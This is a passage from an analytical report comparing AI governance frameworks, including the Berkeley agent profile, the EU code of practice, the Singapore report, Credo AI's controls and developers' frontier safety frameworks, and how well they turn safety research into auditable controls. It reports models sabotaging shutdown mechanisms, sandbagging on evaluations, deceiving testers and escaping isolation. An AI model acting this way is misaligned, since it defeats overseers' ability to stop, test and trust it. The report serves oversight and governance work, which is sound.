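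The profile is not binding, but it offers a good rule for dividing the work. An organisation should take on a task if it has enough information and capability to act, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. Under this rule, a developer would test its model for sandbagging, and the manufacturer would test how its assistant handles warranty claims. The rule also works for a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, a case that a simple list of developers' and deployers' duties may not cover.

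### Shutting down an agent that works around it

Berkeley published a second profile, for agents, in February 2026. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) names six authors, five of whom also worked on the earlier profile. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), the profile cites evidence that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests. It recommends automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a set threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to keep the agent from circumventing either. NIST's Generative AI Profile has protocols for deactivating a system but no measure to keep the system from interfering with them.

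The Stanford commentary calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents, but objects that it doesn't explain how a shutdown mechanism would still work if an agent tried to get around it. The commentary also points out that stopping one agent doesn't stop the other agents it has delegated work to. The second objection is more useful to a company because staff could easily forget to test whether those other agents stop too.

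The commentary is less convincing on human oversight. It describes the profile's checkpoints as reviews of what has already happened, but one listed trigger is a request outside the agent's agreed scope, and a checkpoint there could stop the action before it happens. The commentary's author also promotes a rival list of 48 controls.

This profile is also voluntary, but a deployer could follow its advice on shutdown and produce evidence of doing so. The manufacturer could tell a test copy of its assistant to complete 50 refunds, let it pass some to two other agents, and stop it halfway. A log showing only that someone pressed the stop button would not be enough, so staff would then check that all three agents had stopped, that none had altered the shutdown software, and that their passwords no longer worked.

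### A requirement that moves with the research

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice has more legal weight. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on the drafts. Signing is voluntary (Meta declined in 2025), but the AI Act's duties apply to the most advanced models either way. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way.

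The chapter covers sandbagging as well as written reasoning. Signatories must test their models with techniques that are at least "state of the art" and that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers. They submit the evidence to the EU's AI Office in a report on the model. For example, a developer could include test scores from before and after the kind of brief retraining that revealed sandbagging in Taylor and colleagues' experiment.

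The phrase "state of the art" allows new research to change what developers must do without a new edition of the code, whereas OWASP's lists change only when OWASP revises them. If someone publishes a much better test for sandbagging next year, a developer that keeps using the old one will find it harder to claim compliance. However, the developer and the regulator can disagree about which methods are state of the art, and an auditor can't settle the question with a checklist.

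### Ten principles for agents

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research, is more useful to ordinary companies. It appeared in July 2026, after a meeting in Singapore that May. Contributors to the two documents include academics, government institutes, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. The companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as least privilege and human oversight, and divides the work for each one, typically among agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms.

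One principle, on failures among several agents, is that deployers should test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, "even if agents have been individually evaluated as safe for deployment". Srinivasan and colleagues measured much the same problem in their sepsis experiment a few months later. The manufacturer could provide evidence by running its four warranty agents together on 500 old claims and reporting the share of wrong letters alongside each agent's own error rate. The report doesn't set a passing score, and following it is voluntary.

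Its contributors describe the findings as exploratory and acknowledge a large omission. The findings cover agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals while "functioning exactly as engineered". An assistant that rejects valid claims to meet a refund target is arguably left out, since nothing in it has broken.

### An alignment control without an agreed test

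Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, includes alignment in a list of enterprise controls. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) sets out 50 risk scenarios and 42 controls, many of which address several risks. CONTROL-037 is "Implement AI alignment validation system". Saeri and colleagues note that it is mapped explicitly to the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.

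The control covers testing whether a system preserves its goals, monitoring for changes in its objectives, and detecting deceptive actions. It also mentions using interpretability techniques to measure alignment. As written, it is broader than anything on misaligned goals in NIST's Generative AI Profile or ISO/IEC 42001.

It becomes harder to judge during an audit. Eisenberg and colleagues illustrate their guidance with CONTROL-001, on access to AI systems, and list the evidence a company should keep for it. The table compares that evidence with what an auditor could reasonably request for CONTROL-037.

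| | CONTROL-001: access | CONTROL-037: alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Access policies, configuration files, login records and reviews | An alignment policy, test results and monitoring records |
| Direct check | Try to log in with a former employee's account | No generally accepted equivalent |
| What a pass establishes | The system refused someone who should not have access | The company carried out the tests it had chosen |

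Even specialists with far better access have trouble with the second column, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. A manufacturer could still buy a monitoring product, write a policy, run a 20-question ethics test and file the results under CONTROL-037.

So a control can exist in name without a method behind it. Eisenberg and colleagues partly anticipate this by explaining that each control needs a "configuration", a set of concrete tasks for a particular use, before anyone can properly audit it. They also acknowledge that they haven't measured how much any control reduces risk and that companies still need independent evaluation. They created their guidance by merging drafts from two language models. A panel of seven people then reviewed it for relevance and usefulness, but this process can't establish that the instructions work, even if they are sensible.

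*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which proposes a complementary system, also points out that a company can match a control to the right regulation without anyone enforcing the control. CONTROL-001 could also go unenforced, but an auditor would probably discover this by trying to log in.

CONTROL-037 counts as "named only" in this reference until a company configures it. The manufacturer could make part of it checkable by using the test from the section on misaligned goals, in which the assistant handles the same claims with and without a refund target. The company would set the acceptable difference in advance, and an auditor could repeat a sample. The test would show whether that target caused the assistant to cheat customers in the test cases, but passing wouldn't validate its "alignment with human values", so a narrower title would be more accurate.

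### What developers promise in their own frameworks

If deployers can do only part of this work, developers' promises about their own models matter more. Companies began publishing safety frameworks for their most capable models before the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and more followed after it. The frameworks describe which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold.

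*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 80 per cent on audits and nothing on thresholds, while another scores nothing on audits and 60 per cent on thresholds. With equal weights, their totals are 40 and 30 per cent, but the ceiling is 70 per cent. For the 12 real frameworks, the ceiling was 54 per cent, three times the median score.

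| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who makes decisions | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment, meaning measures that reduce risk | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. For loss of control, they typically described planned research rather than measures they would take. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

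The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with a strong audit team that it never mentions would score zero. The assessors also had to use their judgement, and they work at SaferAI, whose proposed framework the criteria are based on. Someone who thinks aviation is a poor model for AI would choose different criteria. But the finding about vague language doesn't depend much on the scoring. If a company writes that it "may consider" pausing development, no outsider can show that it broke its promise.

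The law could make this worse. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. A developer that promises to pause at a specific test score therefore takes on a legal risk that it could avoid with vaguer wording. The EU's code limits the incentive to be vague, because signatories' frameworks have to meet criteria that the companies don't choose.

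In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) studied only the framework OpenAI published in April 2025. They compared its priorities with the 24 risks that Hung and colleagues used to count federal documents. They then classified its provisions by strength as "allow" (the weakest), "encourage", "request" or "demand" (the strongest).

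OpenAI prioritized evaluating three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that improves itself. Coggins and colleagues placed most of the 24 risks outside these priorities. OpenAI treated models pursuing their own goals as a subject for research but not for systematic evaluation. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice or decide without it. The framework states that the group does "not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI may also relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system, as long as it announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor.

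Coggins and colleagues' conclusion that the framework "demands" nothing is weaker than it sounds, because it rests partly on the framework being only a PDF file that no one is forced to obey. By that standard, no written policy could demand anything. They also state that OpenAI's chief executive helps to lead the board committee that oversees these decisions, but they rely on the 2024 announcement of its original members, and he left the committee that September. The framework does include a check, since the board can reverse management's decisions, but management still makes the first decision, and the safeguards could delay its products.

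### Who writes the frameworks for deployers

Volunteers write OWASP's lists, and sponsors help pay for the work. Many contributors work for companies, such as Zenity, that sell security products. They see real attacks and know which measures customers can install. They also have a commercial reason to notice problems that a product can solve. However, least privilege, one of OWASP's main recommendations, often requires no new product.

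ISO's standards are written by committees of experts nominated by national standards bodies. ISO doesn't pay these experts, so their employers usually cover their time and travel, which favours large companies over universities and charities. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way on the technical standards that will support the AI Act. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that just over half the members of CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee came from companies or consultancies. Membership numbers don't measure influence, but a group that can't send anyone to two years of meetings is unlikely to have much influence on the standards.

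NIST's process is easier to join because the agency publishes drafts and accepts comments from anyone, as it did from MIRI, although its staff decide what to keep. Companies with policy departments can respond more often and in more detail. When NIST requested information on the security of agents, for example, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity all replied.

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department emphasised national security and competition with foreign AI, and gave the centre the job of opposing burdensome foreign regulation. The centre stayed within NIST and continued to test models and work with developers through voluntary agreements.

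NIST remained interested in safety findings after the institute's name changed. Two publications from after the change, its guidance on cheating in evaluations and its October 2026 practices on control incidents, follow the research more closely than the Generative AI Profile, which NIST wrote before it. The change may have affected which subjects NIST chose and how it described them, but readers can't reliably infer from the name alone what its publications contain.

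### Auditors before standards

A recent agreement might let research reach developers without passing through any of these committees. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

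The accord addresses a weakness, since many companies scored zero on internal audit in Stelling and colleagues' study. But the companies have to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors will presumably apply. If the standards require only a safety team and a documented process, an auditor could confirm both without examining a model. If they require test results for goal conflicts, a count of control incidents and a check on whether the monitoring works, the accord could turn several research findings into controls at the companies best able to carry them out.

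The accord could eventually help turn safety research into enterprise controls, but it doesn't yet. It is voluntary, and each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. Deployers would benefit only if they could see the results. The manufacturer's purchasing department would learn little from a one-page certificate, but a summary of what the auditor tested, what failed and what the company withheld could answer many questions that a deployer can't investigate itself.

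### Usable controls and costly findings

People who defend industry's role in writing standards argue, with good evidence, that researchers don't know what companies can carry out. The Singapore companion report is most practical where it draws on developers' experience. A researcher might recommend isolating an agent, but Anthropic's engineers explain that a company has to restrict both the agent's file access and its network connections, because a compromised agent can use one to escape limits on the other. An inspector can check both restrictions. By contrast, CONTROL-037 covers the right research topics but gives companies no test to run.

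Critics reply that companies keep out findings that would cost them money or delay a release. The scores for developers' frameworks offer some support. The largest gap between the median and the best practice is in governance. If companies omitted measures only because the science was immature, the gap should be largest in technical areas such as risk analysis. Banks and airlines have used internal auditors and risk officers for decades, so a developer doesn't need new research to appoint someone who can object to a release. Some companies may have such people and not mention them, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

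However, companies do volunteer unwelcome findings. In their replies to NIST, Anthropic and Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a central weakness in human oversight of agents. This is a serious admission because their own products ask for approval, but it is also convenient because a common remedy, asking less often, makes agents faster and more pleasant to use. Planting errors in the review queue would address the same finding, but it would add to customers' costs, and none of the main frameworks requires it.

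The filter also can't explain every omission. Many safety researchers contributed to the Singapore report, which still left out agents that pursue misaligned goals without malfunctioning. Drafters with no commercial interest face a shortage of tests too. Industry influence is a more likely explanation when a framework makes a workable measure optional, as with separating untrusted text from an agent's decisions, or when a developer keeps the right to ignore its own safety advisers.

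Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if they can see what the drafters rejected. They can see how MIRI's proposals were changed because both its comment and NIST's drafts are public. ISO's committee drafts generally aren't, so a researcher can't easily find out whether anyone proposed that ISO/IEC 42001 require a test after fine-tuning, or who opposed it. Committees could keep their industry members and still publish a short list of the requirements they rejected, with the reason for each. Researchers could then see which requirements were rejected for lack of a reliable test and work on those tests next, and customers could decide whether they agree that a requirement was too expensive.
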